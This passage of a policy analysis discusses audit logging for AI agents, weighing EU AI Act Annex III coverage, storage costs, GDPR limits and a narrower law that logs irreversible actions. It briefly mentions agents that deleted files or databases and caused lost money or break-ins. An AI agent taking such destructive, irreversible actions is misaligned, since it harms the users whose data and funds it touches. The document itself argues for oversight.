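*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues for stronger logging of agents. Agents call tools and pass work to other agents, so an audit trail has to reconstruct a chain of decisions and actions, not just one output. The paper cites recommendations from China's national computer emergency team for OpenClaw, the software behind Lobstar Wilde. They call for a complete mechanism for auditing operational logs and, unlike Annex III, apply because the software is an agent, regardless of how it is used.

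*Right to History* goes further and argues that people should have a right to a complete, tamper-evident record of every action an agent takes on their hardware. Such a record would help a developer whose agent has deleted files, but it would be less useful to outsiders such as Hugging Face because it would belong to the person running the agent.

The European Commission defends Annex III's narrow list of high-risk uses as a way to spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret "high-risk" broadly. Besides meeting the logging requirements, the provider of a high-risk system has to run a risk management system, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. Adding coding assistants to Annex III would impose all of these duties on their providers.

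The storage that logs need depends on how detailed they are. For the 50 developers whose agents run 5,000 commands a day, six months of action log entries would take up less than 1 GB. Logging every process start and file write over the same period would take about 4.6 TB.

A stronger objection to keeping full transcripts is that they may contain personal data about customers and staff. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows companies to keep only the records they need. The paper's proposed checks include deletion rules. For trading bots, opponents can also point to existing market rules, because the Commission has to consider whether other EU laws already prevent the risk before it adds a use to Annex III.

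The Commission can add uses to the list only within the eight existing areas, and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. It has to consider how independently a system acts and whether people can reverse the result, which would favour including a DevOps agent that can delete databases. But the main harm in these cases was lost data, lost money or a break-in, which is harder to count as a threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. No existing area covers coding assistants in general, so including them would probably take a new law.

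A new law could require logging without imposing the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, and only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. Each log entry would have to include the action's arguments, the credential used and the approver.
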